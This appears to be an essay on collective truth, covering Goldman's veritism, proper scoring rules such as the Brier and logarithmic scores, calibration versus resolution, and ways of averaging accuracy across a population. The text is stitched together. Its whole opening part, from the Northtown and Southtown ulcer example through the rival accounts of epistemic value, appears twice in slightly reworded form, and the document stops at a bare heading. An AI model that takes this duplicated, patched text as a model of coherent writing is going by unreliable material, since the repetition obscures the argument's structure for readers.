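# Collective truth as a goal for society, and how it could be measured

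## What it means for a society's beliefs to be more accurate

Collective truth is the accuracy of the beliefs that a society's members hold. It differs from consensus, which is how far they agree. Suppose that bacteria cause stomach ulcers, and imagine two towns of a thousand people each. In Northtown, everyone believes that excess acid causes ulcers. In Southtown, 700 people believe that bacteria cause them and 300 blame acid. Southtown has less consensus than Northtown but more collective truth, because 700 of its residents are right about the cause and none of Northtown's are.

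Medicine once resembled Northtown. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Epistemology* (2001) recounts that researchers at the end of the nineteenth century were considering both the acid and the bacterial hypotheses, and that early results favoured acid. A scientific consensus formed around acid, and researchers dropped the bacterial hypothesis for a long time, although it turned out to be correct.

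Philosophers sometimes describe a person as believing a claim, disbelieving it or suspending judgement, and sometimes describe belief more finely, as a matter of degree. A credence is a number for that degree, from 0 (certain that the claim is false) to 1 (certain that it is true). Accuracy is closeness to the truth. Alvin Goldman's essay *Social Epistemology* (1999) gives the example of someone whose credence in a claim rises from 0.4 to 0.8. That person has become more accurate if the claim is true and less accurate if it is false.

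If everyone is right about a yes-or-no question, everyone agrees, but people can also agree on the wrong answer. When 90% of a town's residents are right, at least 90% of them agree, but the same level of agreement is possible when only 10% are right. Residents who all have a credence of exactly 0.5 also agree completely, though none of them has any idea which answer is right.

### Veritism

*Knowledge in a Social World* (1999), by the American philosopher Goldman, bases a theory of social institutions on accuracy, which he called veritism. Veritists hold that true belief is the fundamental good in matters of knowledge and belief, and they judge practices by how much true belief they produce. Goldman had already argued for a truth-linked standard in *Foundations of social epistemics* (1987), where he rejected relativism, "consensualism" and "expertism". He granted that agreement keeps the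 peace, which is worth having, but objected that a society that agreed that the earth was flat would have achieved nothing intellectually.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Consequentialism* sets out a procedure for evaluating a social practice, such as a way of running trials. The first step is to specify the range of situations to which people do or could apply the practice. The next is to work out how accurate the resulting beliefs are on average across that range, counting only beliefs that answer a question someone is interested in. The last is to compare that average with what rival practices would produce.

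Goldman applied the procedure to courts and argued that civil-law systems, such as those of continental Europe, reach correct verdicts more often than common-law systems. Civil-law courts use trained judges instead of lay jurors, exclude less evidence, and give opposing lawyers a smaller role. The argument depends on accurately estimating how each of these differences affects the share of correct verdicts.

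English libel law used to require newspapers to prove the truth of what they printed, a rule against falsehood that may have made the public's beliefs less accurate. In 2006 Britain's Law Lords ruled for the European edition of the *Wall Street Journal*. The newspaper had reported that Saudi Arabia was monitoring prominent bank accounts, but had no way to prove this in open court. In *Social Epistemology*, Goldman (2009) interprets the old rule as an attempt to prevent false beliefs, but one that also kept true stories out of print. He thinks the ruling was arguably a gain on balance.

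His best evidence comes from forensic science. The economist Roger Koppl observed that each American jurisdiction typically relies on one laboratory, whose staff know that prosecutors hope for a match. Koppl and colleagues mimicked this arrangement in an experimental game and found that the error rate was two-thirds lower when three competing senders submitted reports than when only one did. The participants were not forensic scientists, so the size of the effect may not carry over to real crime labs. But veritists want to be able to do what this experiment did, which is change the rules of an institution and see whether people end up with fewer false beliefs.

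People can sometimes judge how accurate a practice was when better evidence arrives later. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Epistemology* gives this as one response to the worry that grading a practice for accuracy requires already knowing the answers, which would make the practice unnecessary. Medieval courts, for example, gave up trial by ordeal partly because later confessions and new eyewitnesses showed that the ordeal had condemned innocent people.

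Goldman and Moshe Shaked proved that a person who updates credences by Bayes' rule, and who knows how likely the evidence is under each hypothesis, can expect to become more accurate. This holds as long as the person does not start out certain and the evidence is more likely under one hypothesis than the other.

Suppose, for example, that a doctor gives a patient a 20% chance of having a disease and orders a test that comes back positive for 90% of the sick and 10% of the healthy. After a positive result the doctor's credence in the disease should be about 0.69, and after a negative one about 0.03. If the patient is sick, the doctor's credence in the truth (that the patient is sick) rises on average from 0.20 to about 0.63. If the patient is healthy, credence in the truth (that the patient is not sick) rises on average from 0.80 to about 0.91. The doctor can expect to become more accurate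 on average in either case, and we can work this out without knowing which patients are sick, as long as we know the test's error rates. Goldman extends the result to testimony, where a listener would need equally good figures for how often speakers tell the truth, and he admits that such figures are hard to get.

### Why a society might want accurate beliefs

Goldman thinks people have both an intrinsic and an extrinsic interest in true belief. The intrinsic interest is curiosity. People want to know how old the universe is, or whether a great-grandfather deserted from the army, and they mind being wrong even when nothing they do depends on the answer. If having true beliefs is good for one person, a society with more of them is better off in at least one respect. Goldman treats intellectual value as one value among several and accepts that others can outweigh it.

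The case for accuracy as a means is easier to accept. A jury needs a correct view of the facts to reach a just verdict, and citizens need correct reports because they have to act on them. If there is a chemical hazard at the edge of a town, one person can find it and tell everyone with far less effort than if every resident went looking. This saves effort only if residents tend to believe the people who report truths and disbelieve those who report falsehoods. Some political theorists similarly defend democracy as a good way of finding out what would serve the common good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy casts doubt on this defence as applied to real debate, much of which, especially in the United States, consists of messages designed to distort the facts.

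The two reasons lead to different conclusions in practice. Someone who wants accuracy only as a means has no reason to care about a question that affects no decision, and may sometimes prefer ignorance. For example, the secret ballot curbed vote buying because buyers could no longer find out how anyone had voted. Goldman came to accept such cases. By 2009 he was proposing that social epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge in its social setting, should keep true belief as its central value without insisting that more of it is always better for everyone.

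### Rival accounts of what is epistemically good

Epistemologists once assumed that truth was the fundamental good of their subject. According to *In Defence of Veritism* (Pritchard, 2021), they now tend to assume that it is not. Some, including Timothy Williamson, Alan Millar and Christoph Kelp, treat knowledge as the fundamental good instead. Goldman often uses "knowledge" loosely to mean true belief, but knowledge in the usual sense requires more, since a lucky guess can be true without being knowledge.

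Suppose half the people in Southtown who believe bacteria cause ulcers learned it from a clinical trial, and the other half from a horoscope. The two groups are equally accurate, but the beliefs of those who read the trial seem better. Critics of veritism make this point by comparing beliefs to coffee. People value a good coffee machine because it makes good coffee, but if two cups are identical, it doesn't matter which machine made them. By the same reasoning, someone who cares only about truth should be indifferent between a true belief with good grounds and one without them.

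Pritchard replies that the comparison fails because a well-grounded belief comes with other true beliefs that support it, whereas a well-made cup of coffee does not come with further cups. A veritist can therefore prefer the trial readers because they hold more true beliefs. I find this persuasive as far as it goes. It also implies that a survey with one question about ulcers could not distinguish the two groups, but one with ten related questions probably could.

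## What it means for a society's beliefs to be more accurate

Collective truth is the accuracy of the beliefs that the members of a society hold. It differs from consensus, which is the extent to which they hold the same beliefs. Suppose that bacteria cause stomach ulcers, and imagine two towns of a thousand people. In Northtown everyone believes that excess acid causes ulcers. In Southtown 700 people believe that bacteria cause them and 300 blame acid. Southtown has more collective truth on this question, even though Northtown has perfect consensus.

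Medicine once resembled Northtown. At the end of the nineteenth century researchers were considering both the acid and bacterial hypotheses, and early results favoured acid, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Epistemology* (2001) recounts. A consensus formed around acid, and researchers dropped the bacterial hypothesis for a long time, though it turned out to be correct.

Philosophers describe belief in two ways. In the simpler description, a person believes a claim, disbelieves it or suspends judgement. In the more detailed one, a person has a credence in the claim, which is a degree of belief from 0 (certain that the claim is false) to 1 (certain that it is true). Accuracy is closeness to the truth. In an example from Alvin Goldman's essay *Social Epistemology* (1999), someone's credence in a claim rises from 0.4 to 0.8, which makes that person more accurate if the claim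 is true and less accurate if it is false.

Accuracy limits how much people can disagree, but people can agree without being accurate. If 90% of a town's residents are right about a yes-or-no question, at least 90% of them agree on the answer. But 90% can also agree when only 10% are right, and if everyone agrees, they may all be wrong. Residents also agree completely if they all have a credence of exactly 0.5, even though none of them knows the answer.

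### Veritism

Goldman, an American philosopher, built a theory of social institutions on accuracy in *Knowledge in a Social World* (1999). He called it veritism. Veritists hold that true belief is the fundamental good in matters of knowledge, and they judge practices by how much of it they produce. Goldman had already argued for a truth-linked standard in *Foundations of social epistemics* (1987), where he rejected relativism, "consensualism" and "expertism". He granted that agreement is valuable because it keeps the peace, but objected that a society that agreed the earth was flat would have achieved little intellectually.

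The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Consequentialism* explains how to evaluate a social practice, such as a way of running trials, by the accuracy of the beliefs it produces. The evaluator specifies the range of situations to which people do or could apply the practice and works out the average accuracy of the resulting beliefs across that range, counting only beliefs that answer a question someone is interested in. The evaluator then compares that average with what rival practices would produce.

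This led Goldman to favour the civil-law courts of continental Europe over the common-law courts of England and America. Civil-law courts use trained judges instead of lay jurors, exclude less evidence, and give opposing lawyers a smaller role. The strength of the argument depends on how accurately we can estimate each difference's effect on the share of correct verdicts.

British libel law used to require newspapers to prove the truth of what they printed, a rule that may have made the public's beliefs less accurate. Goldman (2009), in *Social Epistemology*, argues that judges meant to prevent false beliefs but also kept true stories out of print. In 2006 the Law Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled for the European edition of the *Wall Street Journal*, which could not prove in open court its report that Saudi Arabia was monitoring prominent bank accounts. Goldman thinks the ruling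 was arguably a gain on balance.

Forensic science offers something closer to a test. The economist Roger Koppl observed that each jurisdiction relies on a single crime laboratory, whose staff know that prosecutors prefer a match. He and his colleagues mimicked this arrangement in an experimental game and found that the error rate was two-thirds lower with three competing senders of reports than with one. The size of the effect may not carry over to working crime laboratories, which are very different from a game. Still, this is the kind of work veritists want, in which researchers change an institution's rules and see whether people end up with fewer false beliefs.

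Evidence that arrives later can sometimes show how accurate a practice was. Medieval courts gave up trial by ordeal partly because later confessions and new eyewitnesses showed that it had produced many wrong guilty verdicts. Another version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Epistemology* gives this as one response to the objection that grading a practice for accuracy requires already knowing the answers, which would make the practice unnecessary.

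Goldman and Moshe Shaked proved that people can expect their credences to become more accurate if they update by Bayes' rule and know how likely the evidence is under each hypothesis. The result requires that they not start out certain and that the evidence be more likely under one hypothesis than under the other.

Suppose a doctor thinks a patient has a 20% chance of having a disease and orders a test that comes back positive for 90% of the sick and 10% of the healthy. The doctor's credence in the disease should be about 0.69 after a positive result and about 0.03 after a negative one. If the patient is sick, the doctor's credence in the truth rises on average from 0.20 to about 0.63. If the patient is healthy, it rises on average from 0.80 to about 0.91. The doctor can therefore expect the test to make their belief more accurate in either case. Working this out requires knowing the test's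 error rates, but not which patients are sick. Goldman extends the result to testimony, where a listener would need equally good figures for how reliable speakers are, and he admits that these are not easy to get.

### Why a society might want accurate beliefs

Goldman, as quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, writes that people have both an intrinsic and an extrinsic interest in true belief. The intrinsic interest is curiosity. People want to know how old the universe is, or whether a great-grandfather deserted from the army, and they mind being wrong even when nothing they do depends on the answer. If being right matters in one person's life, a society with more true belief is better off in at least one respect. Goldman claims no more than this, and he accepts that other values can outweigh intellectual value.

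The case for valuing accuracy as a means to other ends is easier to accept. A jury needs a correct view of the facts to deliver justice, and citizens need correct reports because they have to act on them. If there is a chemical hazard somewhere in town, it takes far less effort for one person to find it and broadcast the news than for every resident to go looking, provided that residents can tell truthful reports from false ones. Some political theorists defend democracy on similar grounds, as a good way of finding out what would serve the common good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy casts doubt on real political debate, much of which, especially in the United States, consists of messages crafted to distort the facts.

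These two reasons support different policies. Someone who wants accuracy only as a means has no reason to care about a question that affects no decision, and may sometimes prefer ignorance. The secret ballot, for example, made votes harder to buy because buyers could no longer find out how anyone had voted. Goldman came to accept such cases. By 2009 he was proposing that social epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge in its social setting, could keep true belief as a central value without insisting that more of it is always better for everyone.

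### Rival accounts of what is epistemically good

Epistemologists once assumed that truth was the fundamental good of their subject. According to *In Defence of Veritism* (Pritchard, 2021), they now tend to assume that it is not. Some, including Timothy Williamson, Alan Millar and Christoph Kelp, treat knowledge as the fundamental good instead. Goldman often uses "knowledge" loosely to mean true belief, but knowledge in the usual sense requires more, since a lucky guess can be true without being knowledge.

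Suppose half the people in Southtown who believe bacteria cause ulcers learned this from a clinical trial and the other half from a horoscope. Both groups are equally accurate, but the trial readers seem better off. Critics of veritism point out that people value a good coffee machine because it makes good coffee, but if two cups are identical, it doesn't matter which machine made which. By the same reasoning, someone who cares only about truth should be indifferent between a true belief with good grounds and one without them.

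Pritchard replies that the comparison fails because a well-grounded belief comes with other true beliefs, the ones that support it, whereas a well-made cup of coffee does not come with more cups. So a veritist has reason to prefer the trial readers, because they hold more true beliefs. This also matters for measurement, since a survey with one question about ulcers could not distinguish the two groups, while a survey with ten related questions probably could.

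Pritchard responds similarly to the objection that people keep checking after they have found the right answer, which suggests that they want more than truth. He thinks knowing is no more a separate goal from truth than tasting is for a chef, who tastes the food to find out whether it is delicious.

Other philosophers have put justification first. Richard Feldman, for example, has taken reasonable belief rather than true belief as the overriding goal. In the history of ulcers, doctors who followed the early results were wrong, but they may well have believed what their evidence supported. If so, they met Feldman's standard but not Goldman's, because Goldman values justification mostly as a way to reach the truth.

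Catherine Elgin offers the most radical alternative. She makes understanding the fundamental good and argues that falsehoods can be essential to it, especially in science. For example, physics students learn how gases behave by studying an "ideal" gas whose molecules take up no space, though no such gas exists. A veritist can answer that the students believe only that real gases behave roughly like the ideal one, which is true. That answer works less well for people who learned the simplified account without being told it was simplified.

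Pluralists such as Jonathan Kvanvig recognise several epistemic goods rather than choosing one, and hold that none is reducible to the rest. Most philosophers in this dispute would still count accuracy as important, so their disagreement is a limited problem for anyone who wants to measure a society's beliefs. They would object to measuring only accuracy.

### Facts as whatever a community accepts

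Social constructivists make a deeper objection, that knowledge is whatever a community believes. The sociologists Bruno Latour and Steve Woolgar studied a neuroendocrinology laboratory in the 1970s and concluded that a statement becomes a scientific fact when scientists stop contesting it. On this view, accuracy would mean only agreement with the consensus, so Northtown would have no error to correct, and a pollster could measure collective truth by counting how many people hold each belief.

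Goldman accepts that argument among scientists was the immediate cause of their agreement. But something also produced the traces on the laboratory's instruments, and whatever it was may make the agreed statement true or false. He also grants that people invent many of the categories they use, such as manslaughter and Tuesday. Once people have fixed the criteria, though, it is true or false that a particular man committed manslaughter, or that a talk took place on a Tuesday.

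The constructivist position also has odd consequences, as Goldman points out. When researchers concluded that the pharaoh Ramses II had probably died of tuberculosis, Latour denied that this was possible, because Robert Koch did not discover the bacillus until the 1880s. If scientists' acceptance creates a bacillus, Goldman asks, what happens when 273 biochemists accept it, 271 are sceptical, and five more sceptics who were presumed dead turn up alive, so that the sceptics are now the majority? Constructivists observe laboratories in minute detail, which makes sense only if they are trying to describe accurately what happens there.

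*Truth and Weak Knowledge in Goldman's Veritistic Social Epistemology* (2009), however, argues that Goldman's own account of truth, as success in describing reality, does not necessarily rule out constructivism. A constructivist could agree that true statements describe reality and add that communities made that reality. This may be right as a point about definitions, but it doesn't explain what killed Ramses.

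Steve Fuller, a sociologically minded rival of Goldman's, has a more practical complaint. He argues in *The Knowledge Book* (2007) that veritists apply their doctrine selectively. He says they consider some truths not worth spreading because the public would draw the wrong inferences, which makes knowledge a tool for keeping order. Someone who believes in mind-independent facts can still share his worry about who chooses which ones to spread.

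### Five choices that any measure must make

Anyone who measures collective truth has to decide how to score a belief, how to aggregate across people, which questions to count, how to find out what people believe, and where to get the correct answers. Each decision can change how accurate the same population is judged to be.

A survey that marks answers right or wrong treats a resident with a credence of 0.55 the same as one with a credence of 0.99. Grading credences distinguishes the two, but it requires deciding how heavily to penalise confident errors. The obvious scale, on which a credence of 0.7 in a truth earns 0.7 points, gives people a reason to overstate their confidence.

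The choice about combining people can matter even more. One can grade each person and average the grades (score-then-combine), or merge everyone's beliefs into a single group belief and grade that (combine-then-score). If 490 of Southtown's thousand residents were right, the average would be 49%, and a majority vote would give the wrong answer. If twenty more people were persuaded, the average would rise only to 51%, but the vote would give the right answer. A group can also be said to know something without voting on it. Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, FBI agents in different cities each knew of a suspicious foreigner taking flight training, but the bureau failed to pool their reports in Washington. The former national security adviser Sandy Berger said that "the F.B.I. didn't know what it did know," a remark that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy analyses.

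Nobody can test every belief, and a society gains little from being right about trivia such as the number of bricks in the town hall. Goldman's restriction to questions of interest helps exclude trivia, but it leaves open whose interest counts. It would also let an official who wanted a better score replace hard questions with easy ones.

Beliefs can't be observed directly, and people can give survey answers they don't believe. Tobacco companies denied for years that smoking caused cancer, though it is questionable whether any of their executives believed the denials. Researchers who took these statements at face value would have recorded a mistaken belief when the companies were probably lying.

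Finally, someone has to supply the answer key used to mark beliefs right or wrong, so the key always depends on what people think, even if truth may not. Goldman acknowledges this when discussing whether schools should teach evolution. He is confident of the answer, but admits that his confidence relies heavily on trusting certain experts over others, a choice he says would be complicated to defend. If someone had surveyed the two towns while doctors still blamed acid, and had used medical opinion as the key, Northtown would have scored 100% and Southtown 30%.

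## How to score a single belief

The simplest way to score a credence in a true proposition is to use the credence itself, so a credence of 0.7 earns 0.7 points. Dunn (2021), in *Group epistemic value*, suggests this as one reading of how Goldman measures accuracy. The figures for the doctor's test in the previous section use the same scale.

People can raise their expected score under this linear rule by overstating their confidence. Suppose someone is 60% sure of a claim. If she says 0.6, she has a 60% chance of earning 0.6 points and a 40% chance of earning 0.4, which averages 0.52. If she says 1, she has a 60% chance of earning 1 point and a 40% chance of earning nothing, which averages 0.60. In general, stating a credence of x earns her 0.4 + 0.2x on average, so her average is highest when she states 1.

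This matters even if nobody is trying to get a high score. A campaign that made people more confident in their existing leanings, without teaching them anything, would raise a town's linear score as long as those leanings were right more often than not.

### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule is proper if people can't expect to do better by stating a credence they don't hold. It is strictly proper if every other statement has a worse expected score than the honest one. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, credit Glenn Brier with the first attempt, in 1950, to devise a rule that a dishonest forecaster could not "play". His score is a penalty, so lower is better:

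Brier score = (x − y)²

Here x is the stated credence, and y is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. A credence of 0.7 gets a penalty of 0.09 if the claim is true and 0.49 if it is false. A credence of 0.5 gets a penalty of 0.25 either way.

To see why the rule is strictly proper, let p be the credence someone really has. By her own lights the claim is true with probability p, so the penalty she expects from stating x is

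p(1 − x)² + (1 − p)x² = (x − p)² + p(1 − p)

She can't reduce p(1 − p), which depends only on how unsure she is. The other term, (x − p)², is zero only when x equals p. Someone who is 60% sure therefore expects a penalty of 0.24 if she says 0.6 and 0.40 if she says 1.

The logarithmic score is the main alternative:

Logarithmic score = −ln(x) if the claim is true, −ln(1 − x) if it is false

The expected penalty is now −p ln(x) − (1 − p) ln(1 − x). It falls as x rises towards p and increases after that, so an honest report is again the only way to minimise it. The person who is 60% sure expects a penalty of 0.67 if she says 0.6 and 0.98 if she says 0.9. If she says 1, the expected penalty is infinite.

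Gneiting and Raftery (2005) point out in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* that ordinary right-or-wrong marking is proper but not strictly proper. Under this "zero-one" score, people earn a point if the answer they think more likely is correct. Someone who is 60% sure of an answer expects 0.6 points whether she reports 51% or 100% confidence in it. She therefore has no reason to lie about which answer she favours, but she gains nothing by revealing how strongly she favours it.

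### Why calibration is not knowledge

People are calibrated if the claims they hold at 70% turn out true 70% of the time, and likewise for every other level of confidence. Calibration seems desirable for a whole society, but it may not be enough on its own. Suppose three people each judge the same ten claims, of which five are true.

Ana gives every claim a credence of 0.5. Ben gives 0.8 to five claims, of which four are true, and 0.2 to the other five, of which one is true. Carla gives 1 to the claims Ben puts at 0.8 and 0 to the rest.

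In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed how to split an average Brier score into three parts, which Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, restates:

Brier score = miscalibration − resolution + uncertainty

Calculating them starts with grouping the claims by the credence a person gave them. Miscalibration is the squared gap between each group's stated credence and the share of its claims that are true, averaged over all the claims. Resolution is the squared gap between each group's share of true claims and the share in the whole set, averaged in the same way. Uncertainty is the share of true claims in the whole set multiplied by the share of false ones, so it depends on the claims and not on the person judging them.

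Four-fifths of the claims Ben puts at 0.8 are true, as are one-fifth of those he puts at 0.2, so his miscalibration is zero. The share of true claims in each group is 0.3 away from the overall share of 0.5, which gives a resolution of 0.3², or 0.09. Carla has the same resolution, but each of her credences is 0.2 away from the share of those claims that are true, so her miscalibration is 0.2², or 0.04.

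| | Miscalibration | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Ben | 0 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Carla | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.20 |

Ana and Ben are both perfectly calibrated, even though Ana knows only that half of the claims are true, not which ones. Carla is less well calibrated than Ana but more accurate, because she can tell most of the true claims from the false ones. On the linear score, Carla would get 0.80 and Ben 0.68, although her beliefs differ from his only in being overconfident.

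Siegert's derivation gives another way to read the table. Replacing each of Carla's credences with the frequency at which claims she gave that credence were true produces Ben's credences. Ben's score is better than Carla's by 0.04, which is her miscalibration. Ana's answers require knowing only the overall frequency of true claims. Ben's score is better than Ana's by 0.09, which is the resolution.

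So anyone who has seen Carla's track record could correct her without knowing anything about the claims, by reading her "certain" as "80% likely". No such correction would help Ana. The meteorologists Zhu and Ebert make the same point about weather forecasts. In principle, statistical adjustment can always repair calibration, but it can't improve resolution, which requires learning something about the weather.

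So calibration alone cannot be the goal for a society. A government could achieve it on these ten claims by persuading everyone that they can't tell which are true. Calibration across a population can also hide large differences between people. If half a town is right every time it says 70% and the other half is right only 40% of the time, the town as a whole looks perfectly calibrated. Even when each person is calibrated, the average of their credences generally is not, as Gneiting and Ranjan (2011) show in *Combining Predictive Distributions*. They describe the forecaster's usual aim as making forecasts as sharp as possible while keeping them calibrated. For yes-or-no claims, a sharp forecast is one close to 0 or 1.

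Resolution alone isn't enough either, because a conspiracy theorist who reliably believes the opposite of what is true would score well on it. If Dan reverses Ben's answers, giving 0.2 where Ben gives 0.8 and 0.8 where Ben gives 0.2, his resolution is also 0.09, because his credences separate the claims just as well. But they are backwards, so his miscalibration is 0.36 and his Brier score is 0.52, much worse than Ana's.

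Uncertainty makes scores hard to compare over time. If nine of the ten claims had been true, someone who said 0.9 to everything would have scored 0.09, better than Ben, without identifying the false one. Gneiting and Raftery warn that scores are directly comparable only when they come from the same questions. Forecasters often try to get round this with a skill score, which measures improvement over a simple reference. If Ana's answers are the reference, Ben's skill score is 0.36, because his Brier score is 36% lower than hers. But skill scores are generally improper even when the underlying rule is proper, so a forecaster can gain by misreporting. Murphy found that, for the Brier version, this gain becomes negligible as the number of independent forecasts grows.

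The decomposition also depends on how the questions are worded. Merkle and Hartman (2018), in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, make this point about contests that mix elections, wars and stock prices. Unlike rainy days, "the first answer listed" has no natural frequency across unrelated questions.

The ten claims show how serious this can be. Suppose the survey's author rewrites each false claim as its negation, so that all ten are now true. Ben's opinions have not changed, so he now gives 0.8 to eight of the claims and 0.2 to the other two. His Brier score is still 0.16. But his resolution has fallen to zero, since there are no false claims to separate from the true ones, and his miscalibration has risen from zero to 0.16. Merkle and Hartman propose averaging the components over the different ways of labelling the answers. For a general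 survey of public beliefs, I would trust the total score much more than its components.

### Choosing between proper scores

The Brier and logarithmic scores differ most in how heavily they penalize confident mistakes. The table gives the penalty for each credence in a claim that turns out to be false.

| Credence in a false claim | Brier | Logarithmic |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 2.30 |
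| 0.99 | 0.98 | 4.61 |
| 0.999 | 0.998 | 6.91 |
| 1 | 1 | infinite |

Under the Brier score, someone who is 90% sure of a falsehood already receives most of the maximum penalty. Under the logarithmic score, the penalty doubles as confidence in the falsehood rises from 90% to 99%, and it has no upper limit. One resident who is certain of a falsehood would give the whole town an infinitely bad average, so anyone using this score on the public would probably have to cap it.

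The choice of scoring rule can change which person scores better. Suppose nine of ten claims are true, and one person gives all ten a credence of 0.99 while another gives them all 0.7. The bolder person has the better Brier score, 0.10 against 0.13, but the worse logarithmic score, 0.47 against 0.44. Waghmare and Ziegel note that proper scores rank a perfect forecaster first but can rank imperfect ones differently, even with unlimited data. Among forecasting websites, Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and Metaculus the logarithmic one.

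One way to choose a scoring rule is to ask what people will use their beliefs for. Residents deciding whether to evacuate, for example, might leave if their credence in a flood exceeds some threshold, which is low if leaving is easy and staying could be fatal. Gneiting and Raftery explain that a proper score amounts to a weighting of all the thresholds people might face. The Brier score weights them equally. The logarithmic score puts more weight on extreme thresholds, with about 25 times as much on 1% as on 50%. It is therefore better when the difference between "very unlikely" and "impossible" matters a lot, as it does with floods. For everyday questions about public affairs, the Brier score seems more sensible.

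Neither score gives credit for a near miss. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) discusses an example from Graham Oddie in which two people are wrong about how many stars are on the flag of Suriname. The flag has one star. The first person is certain that there are two, and the second is split evenly between two and three. Adding up the squared errors on "one", "two" and "three" gives 2 for the first person and 1.5 for the second, so the second person scores better, even though two is closer to the truth than three.

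For questions with a numerical answer, a scorer can instead grade credences in "at most one star", "at most two stars" and so on. The person who is sure of two then gets a penalty of 1, and the other person gets 1.25. Waghmare and Ziegel describe the general version of this method, the continuous ranked probability score, which is popular in weather forecasting.

### Accuracy-first epistemology

Philosophers have used scoring rules to argue about what makes a belief rational. In 1998 the philosopher James Joyce argued that the pursuit of accuracy is enough to show that degrees of belief should obey the laws of probability.

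Suppose someone has a credence of 0.7 that bacteria cause ulcers and 0.5 that they don't. These add up to 1.2, when they should add up to 1. Her total Brier penalty is 0.34 if bacteria are the cause and 0.74 if they aren't. With credences of 0.6 and 0.4, it would be 0.32 or 0.72, so she would be more accurate in either case. She can work this out without knowing what causes ulcers. Later theorems extend the result to every continuous, strictly proper measure of accuracy. They show that any credences that break the laws of probability have an alternative that obeys them and is more accurate whatever the facts are, and that credences that obey the laws have no such alternative.

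Richard Pettigrew developed this into a broader programme in 2016. Accuracy-first epistemologists treat accuracy as the fundamental value and try to derive the rules of rational belief from it, including the rule for updating on evidence. Dunn observes that Goldman shares this value but applies it to institutions, while accuracy-first epistemologists apply it to one person's credences.

The argument depends heavily on the choice of score. Suppose exactly one of three candidates must win an election. One voter sensibly gives each candidate a credence of one-third, and another gives each a credence of zero. If inaccuracy is the absolute difference between credence and truth, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Accuracy and Veritist Accounts of Epistemic Utility for Credences* calculates a total of 4/3 for the first voter and 1 for the second. The second voter is therefore less inaccurate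 whoever wins, despite believing that nobody will. Under the Brier score, which squares each difference, the first voter is less inaccurate, with 0.67 against 1.

Joyce therefore needed a reason to exclude plain distance. He proposed that if two sets of credences are equally inaccurate, the set halfway between them must be more accurate than either. Patrick Maher replied that Joyce's reasons show only that the halfway set must be no less accurate, and that this weaker condition admits measures on which the argument fails. In *Scoring rules*, John Norton objects more broadly that the argument is circular, and he argues that almost any slight change to the rule undoes the proof.

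Robert Williams and Pettigrew have since offered a better reason, based on a remark by Frank Ramsey about toadstools. Ramsey thought that if a man must be equally confident that each yellow toadstool is unwholesome, his confidence should match the proportion that are. Similarly, if two of three claims are true and someone has to give all three the same credence, the most accurate choice should be two-thirds. It is two-thirds on the Brier score, but 1 on plain distance. Williams and Pettigrew prove that, among continuous measures that add up scores claim by claim, only the strictly proper ones always pass this test.

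The linear score counts overconfidence as progress, which is a practical reason to use a proper score on the public instead. This reason holds even if critics don't accept that Ramsey's test should be compulsory.

### What "true", "false" and "don't know" leave out

Many surveys let people answer only "true," "false" or "don't know." Ben and Carla would look the same on such a survey, because each got eight answers right. An analyst who treated every answer as certain would give them both Carla's score of 0.20 and wrongly conclude that Ben was overconfident.

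"Don't know" can also reflect either ignorance or caution. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a model in which a true belief has value R and a false one has value −W, so believing a claim is worthwhile only when one's credence exceeds W/(R + W). Suppose two people have a credence of 0.65 in the same claim. One sets R at 2 and W at 3, so her threshold is 0.60 and she answers "true". The other sets R at 1 and W at 2, so his threshold is 0.67 and he answers "don't know". If the claim is true, she gets a mark and he doesn't, even though their credences are equally accurate.

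Answers of "true", "false" or "don't know" also misrepresent changes over time. If a public health campaign moved the cautious man's credence in a true claim from 0.35 to 0.65, his Brier penalty would fall from 0.42 to 0.12, but he would answer "don't know" both times. Someone who had to choose between true and false would go from wrong to right if her credence moved only from 0.49 to 0.51. Asking people how confident they are would recover much of the missing information, provided that they can put a number on their confidence and are willing to report it honestly.

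## Adding up individual accuracy across a population

Goldman proposed measuring a population's accuracy by taking the mean of its members' accuracy scores. He illustrated this with two groups of four people, in which each person has a credence in the same true claim.

| | Credences | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 0.4, 0.7, 0.9, 0.2 | 0.55 |
| Group 2 | 0.7, 0.9, 0.6, 0.8 | 0.75 |

Group 2 does better. The philosopher Jeffrey Dunn noticed that its score of 0.75 could be either the average of four people's accuracy scores (score-then-combine) or the score for the group's credence, graded as if the group were one person (combine-then-score). The two readings agree here only because Goldman's scale is linear. Under the Brier score, Group 1's penalty is 0.275 on the first reading and about 0.20 on the second.

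Dunn shows what combine-then-score misses by imagining ten simple creatures, each of which believes either that a predator is nearby or that none is. With a predator nearby, one system of warning calls leads nine of them to the right belief, and another leads eight. The first system produces more true belief, but both get the same score because a majority vote gives the right group belief under each. A stricter rule that required nine votes for any group belief would separate these two systems, but not a system that convinces eight from one that convinces seven.

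Scoring each person's accuracy and then combining the scores misses the breadth of a group's knowledge. Suppose two vaccine laboratories each employ ten people with equally good scores. In one laboratory the ten specialise in different areas, and in the other they all know the same things. The first laboratory knows more about vaccines, but adding up the staff's scores gives the same result for both. Merging everyone's beliefs into one large set would reveal the difference, but a majority vote would not, because most of the specialists have no opinion outside their own area.

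A laboratory that pools what its staff know should probably care more about the merged set. But Goldman wanted to know how much true belief a practice spreads among people, and Dunn concludes that only score-then-combine measures this. One of Dunn's examples is Indiana, which adopted new school standards in 2014. To find out whether students learned more under them, we have to look at what each student knows, not at what they would know if they pooled their knowledge.

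### Why Dunn rejects the average

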